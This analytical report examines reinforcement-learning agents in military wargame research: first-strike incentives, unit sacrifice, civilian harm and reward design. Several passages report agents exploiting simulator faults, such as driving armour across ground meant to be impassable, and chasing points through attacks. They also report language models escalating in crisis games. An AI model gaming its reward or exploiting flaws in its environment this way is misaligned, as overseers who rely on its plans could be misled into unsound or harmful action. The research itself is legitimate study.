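DARPA and its three SCEPTER contractors have publicly explained how they search for plans but haven't described any plan the search found. Secrecy may be the reason, since Parallax said it couldn't share one of its military scenarios and Military & Aerospace Electronics calls the whole programme classified. The closest thing to a published strategy is the set of course-of-action traces (step-by-step records of plans) that Harradon and colleagues generated in their extended *StarCraft II*, but the abstract doesn't describe what those plans did. Charles River says its system produces "creative" improvements,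 but without a published example, readers can't judge whether an officer would find them creative, obvious or unacceptable.

A Marine Corps tournament may let more people see a planning engine in action. *Military service members to square off against AI in ‘Mindgame’ tournament* (Harper, 2026) reports that service members, government civilians and defence contractors will play against an AI-controlled enemy from 1 December 2026 to 1 April 2027. The games will use Command Professional Edition and include drone swarms and carrier strike groups. The company Strategy Robot built the AI opponent. The Marine Corps says it uses game theory to create courses of action and adapt them during play. The Marines' announcement doesn't mention reinforcement learning, and Harper reports no connection with SCEPTER or DISCORD.

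The human players will be able to change their plans, which makes this a tougher test than the fixed Red plan in OpSim. They will also have a language model to help them find mistakes in their games. If the Marine Corps publishes the game records as well as the scores, analysts could see how the engine opens a battle, which forces it sacrifices, and whether it changes its approach once players have learned to anticipate it.

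## Did the agents converge on striking first?

In nearly all the published experiments, the war has already begun when the simulation starts, so they can't show whether trained agents would start one. The results on when agents attacked once a battle was under way are mixed.

An agent could "strike first" by starting a war, pre-empting an attack it expects, or making an early attack in a war already under way. Japan started a war with the United States by bombing Pearl Harbor in 1941. Israel bombed Egypt's airfields in June 1967, saying it expected an attack. At Midway in 1942, six months into the war between Japan and the United States, American dive-bombers crippled three Japanese carriers before Japan had launched any aircraft against the American carriers.

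One way to tell these acts apart is to ask what would have happened if the attacker had held back. If the Americans had not attacked at Midway, the war would have gone on and the Japanese might have struck first. Before Pearl Harbor, the two countries were at peace. To test whether an agent starts wars, a simulation must leave the two sides at peace if the agent does nothing. To test pre-emption, it needs an enemy that may or may not be about to attack, so that the agent has to judge the danger.

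### What the published scenarios can test

Tiger Claw, the two British battles and the German ReLeGSim battles all begin with one side already attacking or under orders to attack. An agent that attacks immediately in any of them shows only that it attacks early in a war already under way.

Even in that narrow sense, the agents didn't all behave alike. One Tiger Claw agent did most of its damage early, the British agent's aircraft waited so they could attack together, and two of the Red agents in Atlatl never attacked.

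Atlatl comes closest to giving agents a choice about whether to fight. In Cannon and Goericke's simplest battle, Red is stationary and fires only at Blue units next to it, so neither side fires if Blue stays away for all 20 turns. Most of their agents learned to attack anyway.

The scoring explains the attacks. According to Black and Darken, Atlatl scores kills, losses and the holding of urban areas, so a game without fighting scores zero on a board with no city. Cannon and Goericke's training ignored negative scores, so even a failed attack could not score below zero. When the board had a valuable enough city, the agents went past Red instead, which suggests that they had attacked for the points rather than from a general tendency to fight.

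These battles also show why a log of first shots is a poor guide to which side started the fight. Blue's infantry can't move and shoot in the same turn, so when it moves up to attack, Red gets the first shot even though Blue chose the fight.

### When a first strike pays

Missile combat at sea gives the clearest reason to fire first. Hughes (1995), in *A salvo model of warships in missile combat*, treats a battle as an exchange of salvos, in which each side fires a batch of missiles at once. Blue's losses in one salvo are

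Blue ships lost = (a × R − d × B) ÷ s

Here *R* and *B* are the numbers of Red and Blue ships. Each Red ship fires *a* missiles that will hit unless Blue stops them, each Blue ship stops *d* of them, and it takes *s* hits to sink a ship. Blue's losses can't fall below zero or exceed *B*. Red's losses follow from the same formula with the sides swapped.

Suppose each side has four ships. In a salvo, each ship fires 1.5 accurate shots and can stop 0.5 incoming ones, and one hit sinks a ship. Red fires 4 × 1.5 = 6 accurate shots, Blue stops 4 × 0.5 = 2, and the remaining four sink the whole Blue fleet. If both sides fire at the same time, both fleets sink. If Blue fires first, it sinks all four Red ships and loses none, because no Red ship is left to fire back.

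The table repeats the calculation for stronger defences. When one side fires first, the ships that survive fire back.

| Hits each ship stops | Ships each side loses if both fire together | Ships the target loses if the other side fires first | Ships the first striker loses to the reply |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 4 | 4 | 0 |
| 1.0 | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| 1.25 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 1.5 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

If each ship can stop 1.5 hits, each fleet can stop everything the other fires, so a first strike gains nothing. Tougher ships also reduce the advantage of striking first. If each ship stops 0.5 hits but takes two to sink, Blue's first strike sinks only two enemy ships. The two survivors fire three hits back, Blue stops two, and the third does half the damage needed to sink a ship. Firing first then saves Blue one and a half ships compared with both fleets firing together, down from four.

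Hughes's report *The Value of Warship Attributes in Missile Combat* identifies weak staying power (a poor ability to absorb hits and keep fighting) as a root source of instability. He was writing about warship design, but the staying power assigned to ships in a wargame would also shape what an agent learns. An agent trained with fragile ships should learn to fire first in this game. That would be the right choice if real ships are that fragile and war is certain, and it would reflect the ships' fragility more than anything about reinforcement learning.

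### What peace has to be worth

So far the fleets have had no reason to hold fire. Suppose Blue earns a point for each Red ship it sinks and loses a point for each of its own, and that Blue also earns V points if neither side fires. The battle ends after one exchange. With the fragile ships, Blue's score is:

| | Red holds fire | Red fires |
|---|---|---|
| Blue fires | +4 | 0 |
| Blue holds fire | V | −4 |

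If V is zero, firing is better whatever Red does. An agent trained on this score should learn to fire every time, but that wouldn't be evidence of aggression, because the agent had no good alternative.

Once peace has a value, the choice depends on the chance that Red fires, p. Firing earns 4(1 − p) on average, and holding fire earns (1 − p)V − 4p. Holding fire is better when

V > 4 ÷ (1 − p)

If Red is certain to hold fire, holding fire is the better choice only when peace is worth more than 4 points, the value of sinking the whole Red fleet. That threshold rises to 5.3 points if there is a one-in-four chance that Red fires, 8 at an even chance, and 40 at nine in ten. With defences that stop 1.5 hits per ship, firing earns no points, so peace needs only to be worth more than zero, as long as there is some chance that Red holds fire.

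Raising the penalty for lost ships doesn't make the agent more cautious in this game. If Red fires, Blue loses all four ships whether or not it fires too, so a higher penalty lowers Blue's score equally in both cases. If Red holds fire, Blue loses no ships either way. Either better defences or points for peace can keep the agent from shooting.

Training can also lead two agents into war when both would do better at peace. Suppose V is 6, which is more than either side could earn by fighting. In self-play the agents may begin by choosing at random, so each fires half the time. Holding fire then earns 0.5 × 6 − 0.5 × 4 = 1 point on average, and firing earns 2. Both agents learn to fire more often, which makes holding fire even worse, and they settle on firing simultaneously, which earns each of them 0. If each had started out firing only a quarter of the time, holding fire would have earned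 3.5 points against 3 for firing, and they would probably have settled on peace. The scoring is the same in both cases, so an experimenter who ran the training only once could easily mistake an effect of the starting point for an underlying preference.

The 2026 US solicitation for a self-play planner calls for a zero-sum score, which couldn't include this kind of reward because both sides would gain from it.

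### How time affects the choice

Discounting, which makes later rewards count for less, usually favors striking first because the reward for a strike comes immediately, while the rewards for peace accumulate slowly. Suppose an agent receives a small reward for each step of peace, and a successful first strike immediately gives it 4 points and ends the game. If Red will never fire, an agent with a discount factor of 0.99 should hold fire when the reward for peace is more than 0.04 points a step. With a discount factor of 0.93, that threshold rises to 0.28 points a step, seven times as much.

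The effect is larger if the reward for peace comes only at the end. With a discount factor of 0.99, a reward 100 steps away must exceed about 11 points to outweigh the 4 points for striking now, and one 500 steps away must exceed about 609.

Discounting also shrinks the later penalties for starting a war. Suppose a strike gains 4 points now but brings on a wider war that loses 20 points 200 steps later. Without discounting, the strike loses 16 points overall. With a discount factor of 0.99 per step, the later loss shrinks to about 2.7 points, so the strike has a net value of about 1.3 points when the agent chooses it. An agent could therefore learn to start a wider war even if the designer included a penalty for it in the score.

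Bonuses for speed, such as the British reward for winning the coastal battle quickly, have the same effect. A penalty of 0.01 points a step adds up to 4 points over 400 steps. If an agent has to wait that long for its peace reward, that reward must exceed 8 points instead of 4, even without discounting.

But discounting can also discourage an attack. If an approach under fire loses 3 points now and earns 4 points 50 steps later, it is worth making without discounting. With a discount factor of 0.99 per step, the later gain shrinks to about 2.4 points, so the agent should stay where it is. Discounting tends to favour early attack in games where attacking earns points quickly, as it does in many of the published battles.

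*Developing Combat Behavior through Reinforcement Learning in Wargames and Simulations*, a 2020 conference paper by Jonathan Boron and Christian Darken of the Naval Postgraduate School, provides experimental evidence that the discount factor changes how agents fight. The battles were very small. Goecks and colleagues describe them as turn-based attacks on a defender that never moved, in which the agent could see everything. The attackers were all of one type. Losses were calculated with Lanchester equations, in which the damage a force does depends on its remaining strength, and some versions added an element of chance. According to Cannon and Goericke, Boron's battlefield had no terrain features, and the battles were two units against one, two against two, and three against two.

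Boron and Darken found that whether the agents followed the principle of mass (concentrating force at the decisive point) or economy of force (committing no more than necessary to each task) depended on the discount factor. In the three-against-two battle, the agents switched from economy of force to mass at a discount factor of 0.98.

A hypothetical example shows how such a small change could have this effect. Suppose concentrating earns 100 points, while splitting up earns only 90 but finishes five steps sooner. At a discount factor of 0.99, the five-step delay reduces the 100 points to about 95, which is still more than 90, so the agent should concentrate. At 0.97, the delay reduces them to about 86, so the agent should split up. The two plans are equal at about 0.979.

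Boron and Darken's result is only indirect evidence about striking first, because the agents had nothing to do except attack and the defender could never attack them. The discount factor changed how the agents attacked and how soon they finished. It is a reasonable guess that it would also change a decision to open fire, but these battles couldn't test that.

A later experiment at the same school, reported in Ballard's *Training Intelligent Red Team Agents Via Reinforcement Deep Learning* (2022), used an enemy that could learn. Ballard first trained Blue to beat a stationary opponent, then trained Red to beat that Blue, and finally changed Blue's strategy and had the two fight again. Each side had two or five units. Ballard compared values of 0.965 and 0.995 for a "learning factor". This appears to be the discount factor, in which case the two values fall on either side of Boron's switching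 point.

The experiment measured how long Red took to train and how often it won. Three training algorithms took about the same time on average, but they differed significantly in how well Red coped after Blue's strategy changed. Neither measure shows whether Red attacked sooner at the lower setting. Records of when each side first advanced or fired would have helped answer that, and would have taken little extra effort to keep.

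### Learning agents in deterrence and crisis models

A direct test would put agents trained by trial and error in a crisis where they could threaten, prepare, back down or attack, and where peace earned some reward. There appear to be no published results from defence-funded experiments of this kind, though some may exist in classified programmes or less visible journals.

Language models have played crisis games with peaceful options. *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025) reports that all five models Rivera and colleagues tested in 2024 escalated. This is a different kind of evidence from the behavior of reinforcement-learning agents in military wargames.

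Designing a fair crisis experiment for trained agents would be harder than just adding a peaceful option. *What is Escalation?* (2024), a study of how to measure international crises, distinguishes immediate deterrence, in which a state tries to prevent an actual attack, from general deterrence, in which it discourages an adversary from even considering force. The four-ship game covers only immediate deterrence, since both fleets are already within range and ready to fire. Studying general deterrence would require starting the game much earlier, when each side was still deciding what to build and where to send it. Episodes would then be longer, and with ordinary discounting the consequences of a war at the end would barely affect the choices at the beginning.

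It would also be hard to decide which moves count as aggressive. *What is Escalation?* points out that if weakness or uncertainty invites conflict, some of the most crisis-like behaviour may be needed to restore stability. In the salvo game, Red might see Blue putting its air defences on full alert as preparation for an attack. But if the alert raised the number of hits each Blue ship could stop from 0.5 to 1.5, it would also remove Red's reason to fire first. An experiment that counted every alert or mobilisation as a step towards war would penalise Blue for making itself safer.

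Researchers could start with a small experiment in the salvo game, training several agents from different random starts, with each ship stopping either 0.5 or 1.5 hits and peace worth either 2 or 6 points. Every agent should fire when defences are weak and peace is worth 2, and none should fire when defences are strong. If an agent kept firing when a strike gained nothing, the military situation couldn't explain it, and researchers could look for the cause in the discount factor, the opponent or the training run. When defences are weak and peace is worth 6, the result should depend on how often the opponent fired early in training. If some pairs of agents settled on peace and others on war under the same rules, a single run could not show what such agents generally do.

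## Did the agents use forces in ways a commander would reject?

Researchers have reported few such cases. In the clearest one, an early Army Research Laboratory agent drove armoured vehicles across ground that was supposed to be impassable. The laboratory also warned that its agents would sacrifice units for a higher final score, but it didn't describe a battle in which one did so.

### Three kinds of surprise

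An agent's plan may surprise an officer because it is a good idea the officer hadn't considered. Other plans would work but break doctrine or sacrifice units more readily than the officer would. Still others exploit the simulator, scoring well only because the simulation is wrong or incomplete, and would fail in a real battle. A commander can adopt a sound plan as it stands, but developers need to change the reward function to prevent wasteful plans and fix the simulator to prevent exploits.

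The most direct way to identify an exploit is to correct the suspected fault and run the battle again. For example, the British agent's aircraft waited at the edge of Blue's missile range until they could attack together, but the simulator didn't model fuel. The developers could give each aircraft only enough fuel to wait for, say, 20 minutes. The tactic would be sound in that respect if the aircraft still gathered and won, but if they ran out of fuel before attacking, it would have depended on unlimited fuel.

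An agent may fail in the corrected simulator simply because trained agents often cope badly with any change. Cannon and Goericke's agents, for example, began acting at random when their battle moved by one column. Developers should therefore also train several new agents in the corrected simulator and see whether any rediscover the tactic. A tactic that succeeds in the better simulator may still depend on an omission that both simulators share, as can happen with surrogate models.

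Officers must judge whether a workable plan is acceptable, because a simulator cannot. They need to look at the plan and its expected losses and say whether they would order it. A fair test would mix the agent's plans with plans written by people, without telling the officers which were which.

The table applies these tests to the main surprises reported so far.

| Reported behaviour | Most likely explanation | What would help to settle it |
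|---|---|---|
| Armour crosses impassable ground (US Army, 2021) | Simulator exploit | Already settled, since the researchers blamed the simulator |
| Apaches lead the attack (US Army, 2022) | Sound if Red really has no air defences | Give Red air defences and train again |
| Tanks take a northern route around Red (US Army, 2022) | Sound but unplanned | Check the ground, and let Red guard the north |
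| Aircraft wait outside missile range (Britain, 2024 or later) | Sound, perhaps made easier by missing fuel limits | Model fuel |
| Aircraft take risks that a Red commander might refuse (Britain, 2024 or later) | Spends units too freely | Deduct points for lost aircraft, and ask air officers |
| Blue loses most of its units crossing the wadi (US Army, 2022) | Poor play | Train with a better algorithm |

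### Armour on impassable ground

Goecks and colleagues describe the terrain exploit in one sentence and don't say which simulator it happened in. Narayanan and colleagues call the impassable wadi the key terrain feature in the *StarCraft II* version of Tiger Claw, because it forces Blue through a few crossing points.

If the fault was in that version, it could have changed the whole battle. At 10 points for each unit that crossed, 16 units could earn 160 points by driving straight over the wadi without going near a defended crossing. They would earn the same for destroying 16 Red units. In OpSim, a shortcut would have raised the score by bringing Blue closer to its goal sooner. In either simulator, a staff could have mistaken the higher score for good generalship. If it trusted the plan, it would have sent its tanks to a bank they couldn't cross, possibly within range of Red's guns.

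Goecks and colleagues saw the exploit in early experiments, so it may not affect their published results. It still suggests another check on the northern route in OpSim, which is to have an engineer assess whether a real tank company could drive it. Park and colleagues describe no such check.

Agents found other weaknesses in OpSim. In the abstract of *Deep reinforcement learning to assist command and control* (June 2022), Park and colleagues say that training strengthened the simulator because the agents discovered and exploited weaknesses in its design. They think reinforcement learning could in future help test other defence systems during development. *Peering Through the Fog of War*, published later that year, repeats the claim in milder terms and says developers can use such discoveries to make the simulator's behaviour more realistic.

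Neither the abstract nor the later paper names the weaknesses, so they may have been minor or serious enough to decide a battle. The claim is credible, partly because Deanna Franceschini, an author of the later paper, is from Cole Engineering Services, the company that built OpSim, and a company has little reason to invent faults in its own product.

Agents are well suited to this kind of testing because they begin by acting at random. A human tester who knows that tanks can't cross a river may never order one to try, but an untrained agent will. If the attempt succeeds and earns points, training will make the agent do it more often.

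However, an agent is likely to reveal only the faults that help it. If a simulator made artillery much too weak, the agent would stop using artillery, and its plan might look normal. Developers could therefore fix every exploit the agent found and still have a simulator with serious errors.

### Why a penalty for losses wasn't enough

Commanders sometimes sacrifice units, and the losses they will accept depend on what the sacrifice achieves. In May 1940, the British government ordered its garrison at Calais to keep fighting without evacuation, to delay the German advance while Allied troops fell back on Dunkirk. An officer who accepted that order might refuse to lose the same number of soldiers to capture an unimportant hill.

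Goecks and colleagues tried to prevent unacceptable sacrifices by deducting points for lost units, but found this penalty hard to balance against the other goals in the reward function. An agent will still sacrifice a unit when it expects to gain more points than the penalty deducts.

An invented example shows how hard it is to choose the penalty for losing a unit. Blue earns 10 points for each Red unit it destroys and nothing for waiting. It has orders to attack in two separate battles. In open country, a careful attack destroys six Red units and loses two Blue ones, while a reckless attack destroys nine and loses six. Against a dug-in enemy, the only available attack destroys three Red units and loses six Blue ones.

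| Penalty for each Blue unit lost | Careful attack in the open | Reckless attack in the open | Attack on the dug-in enemy | What the agent should learn |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 52 | 66 | 6 | Attack recklessly in the open, and attack the dug-in enemy |
| 10 | 40 | 30 | −30 | Attack carefully in the open, but never attack the dug-in enemy |
| 40 | −20 | −150 | −210 | Never attack |

The commander wants a careful attack in the first battle and an attack on the dug-in enemy in the second. No single penalty produces both, because the careful attack scores best only when the penalty is above 7.5, and attacking the dug-in enemy is worthwhile only when it is below 5.

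Adding 60 points for capturing the enemy's position would solve the problem here. With a penalty of 10 points per Blue unit lost, the agent would attack carefully in the open and would also attack the dug-in enemy. But the agent would then treat every position as worth six Blue units, whether it was a vital bridge or an unimportant hill. The developer would have to know what each objective was worth before training began, whereas a real commander revises that judgement during the battle.

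Both Tiger Claw formulas also assign the same value to every kind of unit. In the *StarCraft II* version, losing a scout platoon carries the same penalty as losing a tank platoon. An officer might accept losing the scouts if they had found the enemy's guns, but would probably object to losing the tanks for the same information.

Park and colleagues also noticed the opposite problem. An agent rewarded for enemy losses and penalised for Blue's own can learn to avoid combat, as it did at the highest penalty in the table. The 2021 OpSim agent, which kept its vulnerable units out of the fighting, may have been a mild example.

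The published loss figures provide little evidence that agents deliberately sacrificed forces. The two agents that learned Tiger Claw from scratch in 2022 had the heaviest losses reported for trained agents, but those losses lowered their scores.

To match the human demonstration's score, the better of those two agents would have had to get about 13 more units across the wadi than the human did, which is unlikely with a force of 16. It probably lost so many units because it played badly, not because it had found a way to gain points by sacrificing them.

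The British air agent is more likely to have sacrificed more aircraft than a commander would accept, because its reward formula deducted nothing for lost aircraft. However, its developers didn't say how many it lost in a typical victory, so an outsider can't judge whether the losses were too high.

### When the exploit was the product

DARPA's Gamebreaker programme, which began in May 2020, paid teams to look for unfair advantages in video games. It asked for AI methods that could measure how balanced a game was and find what would unbalance it most. DARPA defines a game as balanced if two equally skilled players each win about half the time.

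DARPA's *Gamebreaker AI Effort Gets Under Way* (2020) quotes Dan Javorsek, the programme's manager, as hoping to use its methods to create imbalance in the simulated wargames that train US forces. Game companies avoid imbalance because it makes games less fun, but DARPA wanted it because an armed force tries to give itself every advantage.

Each team worked on two games, to test whether its method could carry over from one to the other.

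| Team | Games |
|---|---|
| Aurora Flight Sciences, with MIT | *StarCraft II*, Google Research Football |
| BAE, with UC Santa Barbara and AIMdyn | *StarCraft II*, an Air Force Research Laboratory wargame |
| Blue Wave AI Labs | *SpringRTS: 1944*, *OpenRA* |
| EpiSci | *miniRTS*, *StarCraft II* |
| Heron Systems | *DeepRTS*, *StarCraft II* |
| Lockheed Martin, with Cycorp | Multi-agent Particle Environment, *SpringRTS: 1944* |
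| Northrop Grumman, with Hazard Software and Matrix Games | *Command: Modern Operations*, *TORCS* |
| Purdue University | *microRTS*, *StarCraft II* |
| Radiance Technologies, with BreakAway Games | *FreeCiv*, *Zero-K* |

DARPA's *Gamebreaker* solicitation set out two nine-month phases. Teams would first measure the game's balance, then change a weapon, capability or rule and measure the effect. They had to estimate how much each weapon or tactic added to a side's chance of winning, and were expected to derive a formula for that balance. They could then use the formula to look for the smallest change that would unbalance the game. DARPA expected most teams to need artificial players to generate enough games, but it didn't require reinforcement learning.

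Win rates alone can't distinguish a real military advantage from a programming mistake. Suppose two equally skilled players, Blue and Red, each win 50% of their games. A new missile raises Blue's win rate to 65%, while a mistake that lets Blue's tanks drive over rivers raises it to 80%.

DARPA anticipated part of this problem. It required the teams to predict the effects of changes the government chose, partly to avoid "trivial or absurd solutions". That would test whether a method worked on changes its developers hadn't picked, but not whether the game resembled war.

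Northrop Grumman's project came closest to a military wargame. According to Breaking Defense's *DARPA Wants Wargame AI To Never Fight Fair*, the company's AI would search *Command: Modern Operations* for "broken states", in which one player gains an unexpected advantage while staying within the rules. The rules are a weak safeguard because they permit whatever the code allows, even if a coding error lets tanks cross a river. The company could remove some false advantages by replacing the game's public data on missile speeds and sensor ranges with more accurate figures.

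DARPA lists the programme as complete but gives no results on its page, though individual teams may have published their own. BAE worked with AIMdyn again on SCEPTER, DARPA's search for campaign plans, so some of the methods may have carried over.

Searching for small changes that unbalance a game could also help test an agent's plan. In the *StarCraft II* version of Tiger Claw, for example, researchers could lower the helicopters' estimated toughness by 10% and run the agent's attack again. If Blue went from winning nearly every battle to losing most of them, the plan would depend on a guess about the helicopters' toughness, and a commander should know that before adopting it.

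### Games and real command

A plan that works in a simulator with no programming faults can also fail outside it, because war is less regular than a game. In *Exploring the Feasibility and Utility of Machine Learning-Assisted Command and Control*, a RAND study for the Air Force, Walsh, Menthe and colleagues (2021) compared ten games and AI test environments with ten military command tasks. They rated each from 0 to 4 on ten characteristics, including how fast the situation changes, how much information is missing and how clear the goals are. Officers from each service helped rate the command tasks.

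The RAND study found command tasks very different from many of the games that researchers use to develop AI. Game-playing programs reach superhuman standards by exploiting regularity, which nature and the enemy keep disrupting in war. Goecks and colleagues paraphrase this as a finding that agents regularly exploit the fixed rules of games. RAND's point is broader than the loopholes this wording suggests, because it includes ordinary regularities such as Go stones staying where players put them.

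Walsh and colleagues report that 20% to 40% of air sorties in the 1991 Gulf War changed between planning and execution. An agent doesn't have to cope with such changes if its enemy follows the same plan in every battle, as Red did in OpSim. Its plan could therefore fail in war even if the simulator modelled the terrain and weapons perfectly.

*Wargaming and AI for All*, a late-2023 slide deck from AFWERX, the Air Force's innovation arm, has a page headed "Past Failures to Avoid". The page doesn't name any failed projects. It gives one rule, never to build your own games, and three questions about a game: how many people play it worldwide, how much real-world data there is, and what loopholes people or learning agents have found in it.

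The reasoning is probably that many players have already looked for loopholes in a popular game, while only a few testers have played a laboratory's own game. This is sensible, but companies usually fix the loopholes that spoil the game, and those aren't always the unrealistic ones. If one missile wins too many matches, the designers will probably weaken it, even if the real missile is that effective. An agent trained on the new version would then underrate a weapon that a commander ought to use.

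### The case for unfamiliar plans

Some researchers see unfamiliar strategies as the main reason to use learning agents. *Scaling Artificial Intelligence for Digital Wargaming in Support of Decision-Making* (2024) argues that most senior commanders have had similar training, education and careers, so they probably approach problems in similar ways. An agent without that background may find what they overlook. The paper cites former world chess champion Garry Kasparov's observation that chess programs had taught people tactics that centuries of human play had missed.

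Park and colleagues make a similar comparison with move 37, which DeepMind's program AlphaGo played in a 2016 game of Go. The move surprised expert players and helped AlphaGo win. Park and colleagues started their own agent from random behaviour partly because imitating an expert first, though it would have shortened the training, might have kept the agent from discovering anything new.

These comparisons with board games overlook that a wargame agent trains on an approximation of war, so a strange move may win only because the approximation is wrong. AlphaGo's strange moves could win in its match as well as in training because the same rules governed both.

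People began learning from chess and Go programs only after the programs had become stronger than any human player. Black and Darken wrote in 2024 that no agent had been shown to outperform humans generally in wargaming. A weaker agent can still have a good idea, but more of its unusual moves are likely to be mistakes.

The usefulness of such an agent therefore depends on how well people can check its plans. Suppose it produces 100 unfamiliar plans, only five of them sound, and the checks approve all five. Checks that catch 90% of the bad plans would still let nine or ten through to the commander, about two for every good one, while checks that catch 99% would let through only about one.

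Another reason for the research, according to Dabholkar and colleagues, is that future battles may be too complex for a human commander to follow. If so, commanders will need more help from machines but will also find it harder to tell a brilliant plan from an exploit.

The published cases only modestly support the argument for unfamiliar plans. Officers already know the best tactics the agents used, such as going around the enemy to reach its artillery or attacking air defences before armour. The agents applied them in ways the human planners hadn't written down, which could still be useful to a busy staff. The furthest departure from normal practice was driving tanks over impassable ground. Nothing published so far compares with move 37, though better agents may do more.

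The argument is stronger when the agent plays Red, as in DARPA's COMBAT. A reckless Red attack can reveal a real gap in Blue's defences, provided real forces could carry it out.

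## Did the agents disregard harm to civilians?

The published experiments can't show whether the agents disregarded harm to civilians, because none describes civilians an agent could harm. The simulations contain tanks, aircraft, missile sites and sometimes a city with no inhabitants.

A simulation can test whether an agent disregards harm to civilians only if it contains civilians whom weapons can hurt and the agent can observe them, or at least learn where they are likely to be. Researchers can then measure how much harm the agent does when its reward includes no penalty for hurting civilians, and whether adding a penalty reduces that harm.

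### Civilians in the published simulations

The table covers the experiments with enough public detail to check. "None described" means the published account doesn't mention civilians at that point, so they are probably absent.

| Experiment | Are there civilians? | Can the agent observe them? | Does harming them change the reward? |
|---|---|---|---|
| RAND air missions, 2020 | None described | None described | None described |
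| Tiger Claw in *StarCraft II*, 2021–2024 | None described, though one version has a neutral city | No | No |
| Tiger Claw in OpSim, 2021–2022 | None described | No | No |
| ARL Battlespace, 2020–2021 | No | No | No reward, because the agents copied people |
| Atlatl, 2021–2025 | No, only city hexagons | No, only the city | No |
| *StarCraft II* attack on a command centre, 2022 | None described | None described | No |
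| British air and coastal battles, 2024 or later | None described | No | No |
| ReLeGSim, 2025 | None described | None described | None described |
| AGAMOTTO, 2026 | None described, though the battle is in a mock village | No | No |
| JCATS navigation test, undated | None described | No | None described |

These experiments therefore provide no evidence of restraint or of disregard.

The later OpSim agent is the easiest to check. Park and colleagues gave it 481 numbers at each step, 37 for each of Blue's 13 units, with none left over. They include counts of the enemy equipment that Blue's sensors detect, sorted into ten categories. A bus full of refugees could appear in those counts only if the simulator misclassified it as enemy equipment.

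OpSim's block on firing at undetected targets was the closest thing to a rule of engagement in any of these experiments. Real commanders also require their troops to identify a target before firing, partly to protect civilians, but OpSim's rule did not depend on who else might be near the target.

Letting the British agents observe civilians would have taken little extra work. In both battles, each unit already received the affiliation of every other unit, so the developers could have added neutral vehicles alongside the Red and Blue ones. Chance and colleagues set a 10-point penalty for leaving the coastal battle, and they could have written a similar one for bombing a village, although estimating the harm would have been harder than checking an aircraft's position.

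Some scoring formulas reward agents for occupying cities. *Mastering the Digital Art of War* describes an Atlatl manager trained to destroy the enemy and occupy every urban hexagon, with more weight on both goals than in the game's normal score. Another manager's reward emphasised holding cities and included a bonus for occupying all of them by the end. Cities also give cover in Atlatl. Agents therefore have reasons to fight in cities, and the score does not account for the inhabitants a real city would have.

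*A Framework for Understanding and Visualizing Strategies of RL Agents* (2022) used a similar formula in a *StarCraft II* battle. The agent earned a large reward for destroying the enemy's command centre. It also gained or lost points for each destroyed unit, according to the resources needed to build it, and lost a point at every step. The formula included nothing else, so it did not account for harm to civilians.

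Researchers who wanted to know whether an agent could learn to command at all could reasonably leave civilians out. The omission becomes a problem when someone treats the resulting plan as advice. For example, OpSim's northern route would have received the same score if it had passed through three villages.

### Politics and society in StarCraft II

US Army planners describe the setting of an operation with eight variables: political, military, economic, social, information, infrastructure, physical environment and time. Most wargame agents have encountered only the military and physical ones. *Investigating the mission impact of non-kinetic variables in the operational environment* (2024) aimed to add the non-combat variables to existing simulators. Its contributors include Goecks, Hare and Waytowich, who also worked on Tiger Claw.

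One paper presents a military scenario in *StarCraft II* in which non-combat problems affect the outcome. It explores reward functions that account for these problems and lead an agent to the best course of action. The abstract says these variables make military simulations significantly more realistic, but it gives no measurements and doesn't describe any agent's plan.

This study comes closer than any other Army-linked work to including civilians in a learning agent's simulation. But it examines how society affects the mission, not how the mission harms civilians. A simulator that included only the first could make an agent's plans worse.

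In a hypothetical scenario, refugees fill the only road through a town, and Blue loses 0.01 points for each step of delay. Blue loses 2 points if it waits 200 steps for the road to clear, but only 0.5 if it shells the road and scatters the crowd in 50 steps. If the score counts the delay but not the harm to refugees, the agent scores 1.5 points more by shelling them than by waiting. In a simulator without refugees, it would have no reason to shell the road. The abstract doesn't specify whether the reward functions counted harm to civilians.

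### Agents trained with rules about civilians

No published command-level agent, including those from 2025 and 2026, appears to have learned by trial and error with a no-strike list (places that forces must not attack), realistic rules of engagement or civilian casualties in its score. An obscure or classified experiment could still exist.

The closest recent work tests language models. *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War* (2025) puts them in a simulated air conflict and sets the same crisis in the South China Sea, Eastern Europe and the Middle East. Its legal and moral analysis covers ten possible strikes, five on civilian sites and five on infrastructure that both soldiers and civilians use. Each target has a fixed number of simulated civilian casualties, such as 210 for a hospital, so the researchers can compare models by the average and worst harm their chosen strikes would cause.

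A designer could put casualty values like these into a learning agent's reward function. They would be crude, because they ignore population density, the time of day and whether the attacker gave a warning. The researchers use them to compare models, not to forecast real deaths. Their crudeness would matter more for a trained agent, which might practise against the same numbers a million times. If the hospital counted as 210 casualties even after an evacuation, the agent would not learn the value of waiting for one.

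### Penalties, limits and bans

A designer who wants an agent to avoid harming civilians can deduct points for each casualty, limit the average number of casualties, or forbid a weapon. These rules can lead to quite different behaviour. In the simplest case, an aircraft has one chance to destroy a target. Success earns 10 points, and each civilian casualty subtracts *c* points.

| Weapon | Chance of success | Expected civilian casualties | Expected score |
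|---|---|---|---|
| Heavy | 90% | 3 | 9 − 3*c* |
| Light | 60% | 0.5 | 6 − 0.5*c* |

The heavy weapon scores higher when

9 − 3*c* > 6 − 0.5*c*, or *c* < 1.2

An agent that loses 1 point per casualty uses the heavy weapon every time, just as it would with no penalty. At 1.3 points per casualty, it uses the light weapon every time. If it loses more than 12 points per casualty, even the light weapon has a negative expected score, and the agent does better by holding fire. So a designer who raises the penalty gradually may see no effect until the agent suddenly changes weapons.

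The scoring formulas in the published experiments in effect set *c* at zero, so harming civilians would not lower an agent's score. If somebody added civilians to those simulators and changed nothing else, the agents would probably choose whichever weapon worked best, regardless of who was nearby. This prediction is based only on the formulas, and no published experiment has tested it.

Now suppose the designer drops the penalty and allows an average of one casualty per attack. If the agent uses the heavy weapon in a share *p* of its attacks, the limit requires

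3*p* + 0.5(1 − *p*) ≤ 1, or *p* ≤ 0.2

The agent succeeds more often as *p* rises, so it should use the heavy weapon in exactly 20% of attacks.

| Rule | Use of the heavy weapon | Chance of success | Average casualties |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each casualty costs 1 point | Always | 90% | 3 |
| At most 1 casualty on average | 20% of attacks | 66% | 1 |
| Heavy weapon forbidden | Never | 60% | 0.5 |

A common way to train an agent under an average limit is to vary the penalty. The training program raises it while casualties are above the limit and lowers it while they are below. In this example the penalty settles near 1.2 points, where both weapons score 5.4 and the agent has no reason to prefer either. If the developers later set the agent to always take its top-rated action, it will use one weapon every time instead of keeping the 20% mixture. If that weapon is the heavy one, the agent will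 cause three times the permitted casualties.

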